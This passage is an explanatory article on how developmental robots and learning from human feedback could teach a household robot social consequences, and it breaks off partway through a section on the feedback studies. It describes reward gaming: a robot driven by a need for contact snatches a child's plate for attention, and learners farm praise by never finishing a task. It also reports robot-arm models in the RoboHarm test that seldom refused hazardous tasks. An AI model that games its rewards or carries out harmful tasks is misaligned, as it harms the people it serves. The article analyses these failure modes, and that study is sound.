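# How robots can learn social and ethical consequences from interacting with people

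## Background: learning from people as children do

Developmental robotics uses principles from child development to design robots that learn through their own exploration and from people. A conventional factory robot has its skills programmed in advance, whereas a developmental robot starts with a body, some senses and a general learning program, and builds later skills on earlier ones. For example, it needs to control its gaze before it can reach well, and to reach before it can hand someone a cup. *Developmental robotics*, an early survey by Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003), described two groups with different uses for such robots. Engineers borrow from infancy to make robots more adaptable and sociable. Psychologists and neuroscientists want to test theories of infancy, which they can do by implementing a theory in a robot and observing how it behaves, or by deliberately impairing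 one of the robot's senses, which would be unethical with a baby.

The field goes by several names. Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues (2015), in *Symbol Emergence in Robotics*, treat "epigenetic robotics" as a synonym, though Lungarella and colleagues had noticed that researchers who used that label cared mostly about cognitive and social development, and less about motor skills or the growth of the body. Asada, Hosoda and colleagues (2009) use the term "cognitive developmental robotics" in *Cognitive Developmental Robotics*. Their core idea is that a physical body gives structure to information by interacting with its surroundings, including other agents.

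Those other agents make a robot's education harder. Take a household robot that clears a family's table after dinner. A parent waves a hand towards the far end and says, "Could you take that?" At the far end stand an empty serving bowl and a child's plate with some pasta left on it. Taking the bowl is a help. Taking the plate may bring tears, or it may be exactly what the parent wanted, because the child has been dawdling for half an hour. The grasp is much the same in each case, and the shape of the plate holds no clue. If the robot is to find out what its action means to the family, it has to learn it from the family. (Any numbers attached to this table, here or later, are illustrations. Nobody measured them.)

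### From Turing's child machine to iCub

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed educating a machine as one would a child. He estimated that sixty programmers might write an adult mind by hand in fifty years if none of their work was discarded, and he wanted a quicker method. He divided the problem into writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would need rather little mechanism, and educating it, which he guessed would take about as much work as educating a human child. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another.

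Turing also described how to teach the machine by reward and punishment. The builder arranges it so that whatever happened shortly before a punishment becomes less likely to recur, and whatever led up to a reward becomes more likely. He added that this doesn't require the machine to have feelings. He tried it himself, but admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also saw that if the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives is roughly limited to the number of them. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. Turing therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels too, such as a language for giving orders. The same limit applies to a family that teaches its robot only by approving and disapproving.

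Systematic work on the idea began only at the end of the century. Lungarella and colleagues trace the field's origins to a reaction against the view of the mind as a computer, in which thought is the manipulation of symbols and the body merely carries out commands. Researchers who accepted that view had little reason to study how people grow up. Their opponents argued that thinking arises from interactions among brain, body and surroundings, which gave them a reason to study how those interactions develop.

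Weng, McClelland and colleagues set out the programme in *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (*Science*, January 2001). They wrote that an engineer usually picks a task, designs a representation for it, and programs the robot to use that representation, which the robot can never go beyond. In their alternative, the engineer designs a body and a developmental program, then switches the robot on at its "birth". People then raise the robot by interacting with it in real time, and the programmer does not know which tasks its owners will teach it. Their prototype, SAIL, learned to navigate corridors after a person had pushed it "for a walk" through similar ones. Its minder let it explore and pressed a "good" or "bad" button to encourage or discourage what it did. The article is two pages long and gives no success rates, so it is better read as a proposal than as an experimental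 result.

The 2003 survey described what "development" might involve. Some of its themes concern the infant alone, such as the suggestion that poor eyesight and weak muscles help a newborn by keeping the world simple. Others concern the infant's interactions with people, such as what psychologists call scaffolding, in which caregivers give a child a lot of help with a task at first and withdraw it as the child gains confidence. Lungarella and colleagues also distinguished learning about objects from learning about people. An object's behaviour follows simple physics and the infant can study it at leisure, whereas the infant and another person change in response to each other.

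Research of this kind needs a physical robot. In *The iCub humanoid robot*, Metta, Natale and colleagues (2010) described one the size of a three- or four-year-old child that could crawl and sit up. It had 53 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), 18 of them in its hands. They published the designs under an open licence, and by 2010 they had delivered twenty of the robots, nearly all to laboratories in Europe. They wrote that newborns have two motives, one exploratory and one social. Some later researchers built the social motive into a robot as a need for contact. Metta and colleagues held that knowing the environment means understanding the consequences of one's actions, for example that a glass breaks when it falls. Other people's reactions to the broken glass are also consequences, and are harder to learn. The iCub group did include interpreting and predicting other people's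 gestures among its aims, and called the whole programme far from complete.

The Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, reviewed the developmental literature and found that researchers typically demonstrate developmental mechanisms, such as self-directed exploration, imitation and social guidance, separately and over short periods. Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026), in *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, point out that simulators commonly model an infant in isolation. Their simulator includes an adult body that can replay recorded episodes of holding and soothing, and a log that separates the caregiver's touch from the infant's own.

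A responsive teacher made a very large difference in one recent experiment. In *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots*, Fukushima and Tani (2026) taught a humanoid to fetch a red cylinder from wherever it stood and put it back in the middle of the workspace. Teaching ran over ten phases of one lesson each. Under one-way tutoring, the robot generated no movement of its own, and the tutor guided its arms through the whole task. Under two-way tutoring, the robot attempted the task and the tutor pushed only where it was going wrong. On ten positions set aside for testing, the robot eventually succeeded 90% of the time after two-way tutoring and 10% after one-way tutoring, allowing errors of up to about 65 millimetres. With a tolerance of about 44 millimetres, the figures were 76.7% and 10%. During two-way tutoring, the tutor also had to push less as the phases went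 by.

Fukushima and Tani's explanation is that a movement the tutor and robot produce together stays close to what the robot already knows, so the new lesson fits in with the old ones. The only human tutor was one of the experimenters, which is a real weakness, although the pattern held when they substituted an AI tutor. The robot also learned only a motor skill, moving a cylinder, and not how its actions affect people.

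### When a person's judgement replaces the reward

A second line of research, learning from human feedback, builds on reinforcement learning, in which a machine acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the reward. This is easy for winning at chess, but nobody knows how to do it for clearing a table considerately. Learning from human feedback replaces the rule with people's judgements.

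Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, catalogued the ways people give robots feedback. People compare two behaviours and choose the better one, rate a single behaviour, correct it, or demonstrate what they wanted. They do so through screens, speech, cameras and, in some cases, brain signals. The system has to turn each form of feedback into a reward score, but people's judgements are noisy, and people adjust to the robot while it adjusts to them.

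The evidence so far is limited. From 199 records published between 2020 and 2025, the reviewers kept the 20 that involved real participants and measured effects on both robot and human. Half of those were pilot studies with fewer than 25 people, and the larger studies did not recruit the robots' intended users. Although the technique is meant to fit robots to people, only one study measured trust and only one measured whether people felt safe.

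SAIL's two buttons were already close to the simplest form of human feedback, so the two traditions have overlapped from early on. Developmental researchers focus on how what a robot has already learned affects what it can learn next, while researchers on human feedback often start with a robot that can already do the job after practice in simulation, and use people to refine its behavior. By 2026, the robot may also start with a model pre-trained on large amounts of text, images or video. According to *Physical AI*, this training provides broad knowledge of objects and how people move, but not of what a particular robot can reach or what will happen if it does. A robot might know that people dislike having their plates taken mid-meal and still misjudge whether a particular child has finished.

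### Reward, value and advantage at the table

Both traditions use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. A situation, *s* (textbooks say "state"), is everything about the present moment that bears on what happens next. An action, *a*, is something the learner can do in it. The policy, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each situation. After acting, the learner receives a reward, *r*. What it tries to make large is the return, the sum of rewards over time:

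G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The remaining terms describe expectations, and the definitions in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) are standard. The value V(*s*) is the return a learner can expect from situation *s* if it follows its policy throughout. The action value Q(*s*, *a*) is the return it can expect if it takes action *a* now and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference:

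A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

In words, it is how much better an action is than what the learner would do on average under its present policy.

In the table example, the robot has just heard "Could you take that?" and has three options. Suppose the episode ends with its choice, so there is only one reward to consider.

| Action | Q | Probability, early on | Advantage, early on | Probability, later | Advantage, later |
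|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the child's plate | −2 | 50% | −2.5 | 10% | −5.2 |
| Take the empty bowl | +4 | 25% | +3.5 | 80% | +0.8 |
| Ask "The bowl?" | +2 | 25% | +1.5 | 10% | −1.2 |

Early on, the value of the situation is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Asking is worth 2, so its advantage is 1.5. The learner then applies a simple rule, stated in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026): make an action more probable if its advantage is positive, make it less probable if the advantage is negative, and change little if it is near zero. After some practice, the robot mostly takes the bowl, and the value of the situation has risen to 3.2. Asking is still worth 2, so its advantage is now −1.2. The robot will ask less often because its own average is now higher than the value of asking. Nobody has punished it for asking, and the family's opinion of the question has not changed.

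*Physical AI* stresses that a robot rarely observes the whole situation, which makes choosing an action harder than it looks in the table. For example, a robot can see a box without knowing how much it weighs. It therefore has to act on its history of observations and actions, or on a belief, which assigns a probability to each situation that the history leaves open. At dinner, the hidden information is mostly what people think and want. The −2 for taking the plate could be an average over a 70% chance that the child is still eating, where taking it scores −5, and a 30% chance that the parent wanted the plate gone, where taking it scores +5.

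### What counts as having learned

Suppose the robot takes the bowl, leaves the plate, and everyone is pleased. It may have learned any of several things that people easily confuse.

Perhaps a robot can predict how people will react. Lungarella and colleagues count prediction among the earliest human abilities. They describe a forward model, a kind of inner simulator that takes the present state and an action and returns the state to expect next. A forward model of the body might predict the position of an arm, while a social one would predict that someone will wail if the robot takes their plate. Such predictions are useful, but they don't give the robot a preference between outcomes, so it could foresee the wail perfectly and take the plate anyway. Teasing and manipulation also rely on predicting how people will react.

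It may instead have learned to act in ways that people react well to. This takes a policy and a reward that depends on people's reactions. It need not involve predicting facial expressions, because the rule above raises the probability of actions that went well before. The weakness is that the behaviour then depends on the reaction, so nothing protects the plate if the child is too shy to protest or the parent has gone to the kitchen.

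Acting well for the right reason is a further step. "Reason" here can mean what the robot's choice depends on, which need not involve a conscience or any inner life. The robot should leave the plate because the child is still eating. If the child has finished, its choice should change even when the faces around the table look the same. If the child is still eating, it should leave the plate even when nobody is watching. Sometimes the right action gets a bad reaction. If someone has left a bottle of pills among the dishes, the robot should move it out of the child's reach, even though the child may howl. A robot that learned only from people's reactions would learn to leave the bottle where it was.

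Turing expected that a teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the pupil, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. Parents teaching a robot at the dinner table are in the same position. They praise the actions they can see, and on most evenings the robot acts the same way whether it is tracking the child's appetite or the parent's face.

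## Choosing the drives and skills a robot starts with

Before a family meets its robot, someone has to decide what the robot can do and what it is inclined to do. In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2023) sort abilities into those that are innate, those a learner develops alone, and those it picks up from other people. To show how much a simple act of help requires, they imagine a toddler called Macer, whose father is standing at a closet door with his arms full of birthday presents. Macer leaves his blocks and opens the door. To do that, he has to understand that his father has a plan, that carrying the presents takes both hands, that the plan will fail at the closed door, and that he could open it himself. He also has to be inclined to help, and understanding the situation doesn't give him that inclination.

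Even a child machine with almost nothing built in needs some kind of reward to learn from. The builder therefore has to install one, but can choose how social it should be.

### A roadmap that begins with contact

Rolf, Crook and Steil (2018), in *From Social Interaction to Ethical AI*, proposed making the robot social from the start. They wanted machines that behave in ways people find acceptable, and were less interested in moral dilemmas on which people disagree. They proposed experiments but reported none, so each part of their roadmap is a design suggestion that needs evidence from other work.

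They begin by making the robot seek interaction for its own sake. Most robots interact with people to get a task done. They take an instruction, carry it out and go back to the charger. A dinner robot that worked this way would miss much of what it could learn, because after it leaves, the family discusses what it did with the plate. If interaction is rewarding in itself, the robot has a reason to stay in the room.

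The roadmap makes faces and voices the robot's first rewards because detectors for them are readily available, while no programmer can write a detector for good company. Infants seem to start with the same rewards. Broz, Nehaniv and colleagues (2012), in *Interaction Histories and Short Term Memory*, collected studies showing that infants find faces attractive, prefer the human voice to other noises, and look longer at a face that is looking at them.

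Unfortunately, a television also has faces and voices, and a robot with only these two rewards might spend the evening in front of the news. Contingency detection, which means noticing that events follow one's own acts, can rule the television out. A common measure compares how often an event follows an action with how often it happens anyway:

ΔP = P(event | action) − P(event | no action)

Suppose the child laughs on 6 of the 10 occasions when the robot waves, and on 1 of 10 comparable occasions when it doesn't. Then ΔP is 0.5. The newsreader on the television smiles 3 times in 10 whether the robot waves or not, so ΔP is 0. Babies seem to be sensitive to this difference. Broz and colleagues cite evidence that babies recognise and prefer behaviour that responds to their own. But a light switch also scores close to 1, because it works every time the robot presses it. The robot therefore needs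 a preference for contingency to draw it away from the television and a preference for faces to draw it away from the light switch. It also has to keep still sometimes to learn how often the child laughs when it doesn't wave.

The roadmap also changes the reward itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, more is always better, and a thousandth smile is worth as much when it arrives as the first was. Rolf, Crook and Steil would instead give the robot social needs, drives for contact that saturate: contact satisfies them, and then they stop pressing. Engineers had already built robots with needs of a similar form, though not always social ones. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020), a survey, covers two of them, Maggie and Mini. Each need has a drive, D, whose ideal value is zero. The drive starts to influence behaviour only when it reaches a threshold, L, and anything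 nearby that bears on the need adds an amount, w:

M = D + w if D ≥ L, and otherwise M = 0

Here M is the strength of the motivation. The reward is the change in the robot's well-being, and well-being is highest when the robot's needs are met.

A robot rewarded for the *change* in its well-being gains nothing by depriving itself of contact to collect the reward for relief, as long as early and late rewards count equally. If well-being is minus the drive, a robot that lets its need for contact rise from 0 to 6 and then brings it back to 0 receives −6 and then +6. If only the relief were rewarded, the robot would gain 6 each time it repeated the cycle.

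A need also gives the robot something to communicate. In *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024), a robot called Reachy has three needs (thirst, hunger and curiosity), each with a set point. It signals whichever need has drifted furthest from its set point with a two-syllable babble. The person learns by trial and error whether the sound means Reachy needs a drink, a cookie or a teddy bear, and Reachy makes a different gesture for each correct choice. The teddy bear satisfies curiosity, and none of the three needs is for company.

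Finally, under the roadmap, a robot should remember its relationships with particular people. Without those memories, it would treat everyone at the table as an interchangeable source of contact. A grandfather who shouts "Thief!" when his plate disappears may be enjoying himself, while a child who says a quiet "hey" may be about to cry. The robot is unlikely to tell the difference unless it remembers earlier dinners with each of them.

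### Tests of the separate parts

No published experiment appears to have put the whole roadmap into one robot. The closest test of contact as a reward came six years before it. Broz and colleagues gave an iCub ten ready-made movements and a pause, and rewarded it for a person's gaze and for taking turns with that person at peek-a-boo and drumming. The gaze reward was 1 whenever the person, who wore a gaze tracker, was looking at the robot's face, and 0 otherwise. For drumming they calculated a score over a short stretch of recent memory:

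score = (½(R + H) − B) / T

T is the number of moments in the memory, R is the number in which the robot drummed, H is the number in which the human drummed, and B is the number in which both did. If T is 100 and each of them drums for 40 moments without overlapping, the score is 0.4. If their drumming overlaps completely, the score is 0. If the person hasn't drummed at all, the robot's drumming adds nothing to the score, however much it drums.

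The robot learned both games and could switch between them depending on how the person responded. When its reward had no short-term memory and depended only on the present moment, it failed to learn some of the turn-taking. These results support the idea that contact can work as a reward if the robot keeps some record of the exchange.

The score also has a loophole, because a robot that drums alone for 80 moments after a single tap from the person gets 0.405, slightly more than it would for a fair exchange. The person in the experiment was a skilled experimenter. Broz and colleagues defended this choice by saying that they were testing what the system could do in principle, and that whatever failed with a trained partner would probably fail with a novice too. The robot could not form a relationship with a particular person, because none of the 107 variables in each remembered experience identified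 who was there, though one recorded whether a face was present.

*Real-time Emotion Appraisal with Circumplex Model for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a small example of saturation. A robot called ROBIN has a motive to greet people, which is largely satisfied once the person greets it back, so ROBIN greets each person once and then moves on. This shows that saturation can stop a behaviour from repeating, but not that a robot can learn from having such a need.

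### How a need for contact produces attention-seeking

At the dinner table, a robot's need for contact soon rewards the wrong behavior. Suppose the robot is rewarded for seeing faces and hearing voices. Taking the empty bowl gets it a quick thank-you, which counts as 1 unit of contact. Taking the child's plate makes everyone turn and raise their voice, which counts as 5. The robot therefore gets five times as much reward from the wrong choice, even though nobody programmed it to annoy the family. Contingency detection makes the problem worse because the uproar reliably follows the robot's own act.

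Saturation helps with part of this. If contact can't push the need below zero, the reward for an action is the smaller of the contact it brings and the need that remains.

| Need before acting | Reward for taking the bowl | Reward for taking the plate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Saturation limits how often the robot seeks attention, but it doesn't stop the robot from choosing the worst way to get it. Without saturation, the plate would earn 5 in every row. With it, a robot whose need is nearly met has no preference for the plate, and a robot whose need is fully met has no reason to seek attention. But the top row doesn't change. A robot that has spent the afternoon in an empty house comes to dinner with its need at its highest, and the plate is still its best option. If the need grows by 1 a minute and begins to affect behaviour at 5, the family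 can expect to lose a plate about every five minutes.

The family could keep the need below the threshold by chatting to the robot while it works, but only when they feel like talking. They could also ignore the plate-snatching, which would remove the reward for it, but the robot might not replace it with anything better. Broz and colleagues describe a similar system in which, when the person stops playing and looking, the remembered reward for the game falls and the robot starts trying other actions, possibly including drumming.

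A more lasting remedy is to let only some kinds of contact satisfy the need, so that being shouted at doesn't count. The robot then has to tell a scolding from a greeting. Even then, if it adds all its rewards into one total, the reward from enough company can outweigh the penalty for the child's tears.

### Pitti's case for building in less

These problems all come from a motive the builder deliberately gave the robot. Pitti (2018), in *Ideas from Developmental Robotics and Embodied AI on the Questions of Ethics*, argued for building in much less. On this view, engineers should not code ethical rules into a robot or add ethics as a separate module, because information means something to a robot only through its body. The robot first learns to predict what it will sense when it moves. It then interprets other people's movements through its own repertoire, following psychologist Andrew Meltzoff's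 "like me" hypothesis that infants understand other people's actions by way of their own. When a prediction fails, the robot revises its guess about the situation. Many such corrections should lead to a sense of self and others, and eventually to ethical conduct.

Pitti sees a practical benefit in a robot that keeps explicit hypotheses about its situation. It could explain them to its user, who could then trace a decision back to the hypothesis behind it. Pitti also acknowledges that the robot must be allowed to "act and perhaps to fail" as it tests one hypothesis after another. A failure matters little if the robot drops a spoon, but it could hurt someone if the robot mishandles the bottle of pills among the dishes.

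The "like me" step is the weakest part of the argument. It may work for children because they too hate having their food taken away. A robot that doesn't eat or own anything can match a parent's arm movement to its own and still have no counterpart to the child's dismay. Pitti points to Asada's proposals for developing empathy in robots, but describes the architectures in this line of work as "still speculative". The robot also starts with more than it seems to, since reducing prediction error is itself a built-in drive. It could satisfy that drive by taking the plate repeatedly until it could predict the wail exactly.

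Rolf, Crook and Steil had a different objection to this bottom-up route: it had not scaled. Stefik and Price, who favour developmental AI, largely support that objection. In the 2024 version of their paper, they concede that the abilities of existing systems do not surpass those of children too young to be toddlers. They attribute much of this to poor communication, because a robot that can't follow speech or gestures can't learn what people would teach it. The roadmap is meant to avoid the scaling problem by starting at a higher level, with social rewards already in place. So far, the evidence for that alternative is limited to peek-a-boo, drumming and well-timed greetings, and nobody has shown that it scales either.

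### Starting from a pre-trained model

Pitti also wrote in 2018 that no robot could even roughly recognise a scene or grasp an object satisfactorily. That is no longer true, because of large-scale pre-training, with little help from developmental robotics. The builder can now start from a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements.

Google DeepMind released two generations of these in 2026. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced control of the whole body, "from feet to fingertips". Alongside it, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presented a reasoning model that interprets video, co-ordinates several robots and is meant to time its decisions to the speed of events. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported that the system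 could adapt to a new machine in a few hours, though DeepMind's figures showed that the robots were slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

The next version followed on 10 November. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as Google's most capable model of this type, and *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. The team evaluated the model on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying bows on gift boxes and pipetting liquids. At Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid made by Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. One model kept track of the task while another moved the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time. The Mercedes-Benz test was a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose how many trials it included or how long the tasks took.

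A robot that can serve food with tongs has much of the manual skill needed to clear a table, and the developmental robots described so far have a much narrower range of skills. However, none of these figures measures tact, because tasks like picking up a metal bracket don't affect anyone's feelings.

Such models should still be strong in social knowledge. A robot built on one may start with the knowledge that people dislike having their plates taken away mid-meal, and it doesn't need months of rewards for looking at faces before it can recognise a scolding. A builder who uses one can skip much of the roadmap.

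A model's knowledge of harm may not control what its robot arms do. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a test that the group Robocurve published in September 2026. Researchers gave three models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2, control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly asked them to carry out five deliberately hazardous tasks. In 300 trials they recorded 22 explicit refusals, 20 of which came from one model on one task. If they divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time, and the other 280 trials produced two refusals. The absence of a refusal doesn't prove that the arm did any damage, or that the model recognised the danger. Still, it is hard to believe that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 didn't know that stabbing is harmful. More likely, what these models can tell people about harm is only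 loosely connected to what they do with robot arms.

### Whether a developmental stage is still worth having

*Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots* (2026) makes a sweeping case for bringing robots up as people are, arguing that people are sensitive to ethics because they have bodies and grow up among others. It calls foundation models (large pre-trained models) "intrinsically disembodied and ethically agnostic" and argues that more training data won't change that. It also argues that neither selecting the data on ethical grounds nor attaching a list of values to the finished model guarantees ethical behavior.

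This argument falls well short of establishing the article's claim. People with bodies and upbringings have committed every cruelty in history, so having both can't be sufficient to prevent cruelty. An upbringing offers no guarantee either, so it is odd to reject the alternative for lacking one. The article presents its claim as a working hypothesis, and supporting it would require comparing robots brought up in the two ways.

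Stefik and Price make a narrower and better argument, that generative models absorb statements without tracking their source or reliability. What such a model learns from interacting with people stays in its current context and doesn't change its underlying representation of the world. The robot at Mercedes-Benz did improve after its initial training, an improvement that Apptronik's chief executive credited to a few weeks of post-training (further training of an already trained model). But that training was planned, and the job had a correct answer. Family members teach in passing, contradict each other, and expect the robot to remember days later what one of them told it.

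One argument against starting from nothing is that developmental robotics, after more than two decades, had not produced a machine with the abilities of a toddler. A robot that started from nothing would also have to discover, by upsetting real children, things that a pre-trained model can already put into words.

Chen and Nguyen (2025) take a middle position in *Foundational Models for Robotics need to be made Bio-Inspired*. They would keep the large models but borrow selectively from human cognition and development, for example by giving robots separate memories for facts, episodes and skills. The memory for episodes is close to what the roadmap recommended for relationships. *Robotics and embodied intelligence*, by GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, similarly recommends using the new systems extensively as tools, while treating the origins of social cognition and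 intrinsic motivation as unsolved.

The evidence favours starting with a pre-trained model and adding an apprenticeship in the household where the robot will work. The robot still needs contingency detection and memory of individuals, because no text on the internet describes how a particular child reacts when a particular robot reaches for a plate. The need for contact is harder to justify. It mainly served to keep an ignorant robot close to its teachers, and a builder can instruct a pre-trained robot to stay and pay attention without also giving it a motive to snatch plates. Anyone who thinks that a robot must have needs of its own before other people's needs can matter to it will disagree. Researchers could test this by having the same pre-trained robot work for the same families with and without a need for contact, but nobody seems to have tried it.

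## Learning from deliberate praise and correction

However much a robot knows when it arrives in a household, it will make mistakes there, and the people who live there will tell it so. Evaluative feedback is praise or criticism that a person gives in order to teach, unlike a wince or a glance that isn't meant to teach. It resembles the reward in reinforcement learning, and using it as one is the obvious first step, but people don't give praise the way a programmed rule gives reward. Much of the research on teachable robots has tried to deal with this difference.

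### How people taught Sophie to bake a cake

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal asked 18 people to play a video game in which they taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The players could send feedback but not orders. They dragged the mouse up for good or down for bad, and the learning algorithm received each message as a number between −1 and 1. Clicking on an object was supposed to make the message about that object. The players earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could do alone at the end.

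Players sent an average of 0.77 rewards per action. The rate rose over the first three quarters of the session, although Thomaz and Breazeal had expected it to fall, and many players said they gave more rewards once they decided that their feedback was helping. The algorithm didn't use information about which object a player had clicked, and several players stopped clicking on objects when they realized this.

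Most players praised more than they criticised, even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Perhaps they felt that a learner needs encouragement, and a few did say they expected Sophie to learn better from praise. Players may also have concluded that Sophie was ignoring their criticism, because it didn't visibly react.

Fifteen of the 18 players also rewarded the bowl or the tray at least once while it sat empty on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing useful with it yet, so Thomaz and Breazeal took these messages to mean "pick this up next". The algorithm, however, credited every message to whatever Sophie had just done. Similarly, if a parent says "good, good" as a robot reaches for an empty bowl, the robot may credit the praise to an earlier action, such as coming in from the kitchen.

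Thomaz and Breazeal responded by giving players a separate channel for guidance. Right-clicking an object drew a yellow square around it, and Sophie then chose among the actions that involved it. Reward still changed the policy afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) reports significant improvements on several measures of learning in a second user study. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), specifies that Sophie needed fewer actions, failed less often and reached its first success sooner.

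The thesis also tested whether Sophie could get better guidance by showing when it was unsure. Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at the object of each action that it rated about equally good, so a long look around the kitchen meant that it had many options. The share of guidance that players gave when Sophie had three or more options rose from 36% without this gaze to 48% with it, while the share they gave when it had three or fewer fell from 85% to 79%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because both categories include exactly three options.) The shift is modest, but the gaze required almost nothing extra and helped people choose a better moment to step in, without teaching Sophie anything directly.

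Thomaz's other change dealt with criticism. In the standard algorithm, a bad rating has no visible effect until the learner is next in the same situation, which may not happen for a long time. Thomaz made Sophie also reverse its last action if it could, for example by putting down whatever it had just picked up. Among 97 people who played online, this cut the average number of failed attempts from 6.94 to 4.37, and the number of actions before the first success from 209 to 165. The total number of actions also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. Similarly, a robot that hears "No!" while holding a child's plate at dinner should put the plate back, and it can do so without refining its estimate of the plate's value. Some actions can't be reversed, however, such as Sophie stirring batter or a household robot spilling soup.

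### When the robot adds up its praise

The players' generosity becomes a problem if the robot tries to collect as much praise as possible over time. Suppose a parent murmurs approval whenever the robot handles a dish carefully, and the robot discovers that it can pick up the bowl, put it down and pick it up again, for an average of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating this forever is worth

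0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.99² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

The robot stops earning praise once it has cleared the table. To match the praise it could earn by never finishing, the final "well done" would have to be worth roughly 50, a hundred times the usual praise, and few parents praise that strongly. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the problem of "positive circuits". These reward cycles are a trap for any robot that plans far ahead and has a teacher who is generous with praise.

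Most teachers give more praise than criticism. Knox and Stone report that 69.8% of the rewards in Thomaz and Breazeal's cake game were positive. They also looked at 46 people who had trained learners in two other games, Tetris and Mountain Car (where a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out). Of these, 45 gave more praise than criticism, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than criticism even though their learners couldn't clear ten lines a game.

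To see how this affects a learner that plans ahead, Knox and Stone modelled the feedback of each of 19 Mountain Car trainers and had a simulated learner maximise the predicted feedback under different discount factors. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance with no discounting, and 18 did with a discount factor of 0.99. The learners that failed collected more predicted praise than those that got the car out of the valley.

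The 19 people had originally trained a learner that cared only about its next rating, and they might have praised a far-sighted one differently. So this experiment probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, but the arithmetic behind the problem doesn't depend on the experiment. Knox and Stone found that it helps to treat the task as continuing, so that reaching the goal starts another round instead of ending the rewards. This solved the problem in some of their tests and only reduced it in others. It suits household tasks that recur, such as making dinner.

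### TAMER: predicting the next rating

An older solution is for the robot not to add up its praise at all. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". It learns a function Ĥ(*s*, *a*), which predicts the rating the trainer would give to action *a* in situation *s*. When a real rating *h* arrives, it calculates the error,

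error = *h* − Ĥ(*s*, *a*)

and moves its prediction a little in that direction. It then takes whichever action has the highest predicted rating.

This amounts to a discount factor of zero, which would normally be a poor choice because the robot would ignore everything that happens after its next action. Knox and Stone argue that it works here because the trainer has already thought about what comes next. When a parent says "no" as the robot reaches for the plate, the parent has considered the tears that would follow, so the robot only has to predict what the parent will say.

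TAMER makes no change when the trainer is silent, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention. If the trainer keeps criticising the action with the highest predicted rating, that rating eventually drops below another action's and the robot tries that one instead, so TAMER doesn't need to try actions at random.

Nine people, some of whom couldn't program, trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game it was clearing about 66 lines per game. Knox and Stone compared it with methods that learned without a trainer. At that stage, the best of these cleared five lines, and the others almost none. Some later became much better, and one eventually cleared more than half a million lines per game, but that took 3,000 games. A robot that clears one dinner table a night would need over eight years to make 3,000 attempts, so a family would sensibly choose the faster learner even if its eventual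 performance were worse.

TAMER also worked on a physical robot. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used two buttons, worth +1 and −1, to teach a robot called Nexi five ways of moving in relation to an object the trainer carried, such as approaching it or keeping a conversational distance from it. Teaching Nexi to approach the object took 27.3 minutes of active training. Nearly all the failed sessions resulted from the trainer and the robot having different information about what was happening. Most often, the object moved out of range of the tracking cameras, and Nexi kept responding to its last known position while the trainer, who could see the object, rated behaviour that looked bizarre. Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the system lost the object. The trainer was the paper's first author, and an ordinary user might have taken much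 longer to work out what was wrong.

TAMER also assumes that each action in each situation has a fixed rating that the robot can learn. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that this wasn't quite true because trainers would expect more as the learner improved, but they hadn't tested it.

### The same step, praised and criticised

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking through green ones. After every step, the trainer moved a slider that ran from −50, with labels such as scolding and a mild electric shock, to +50, with labels such as praise and treats.

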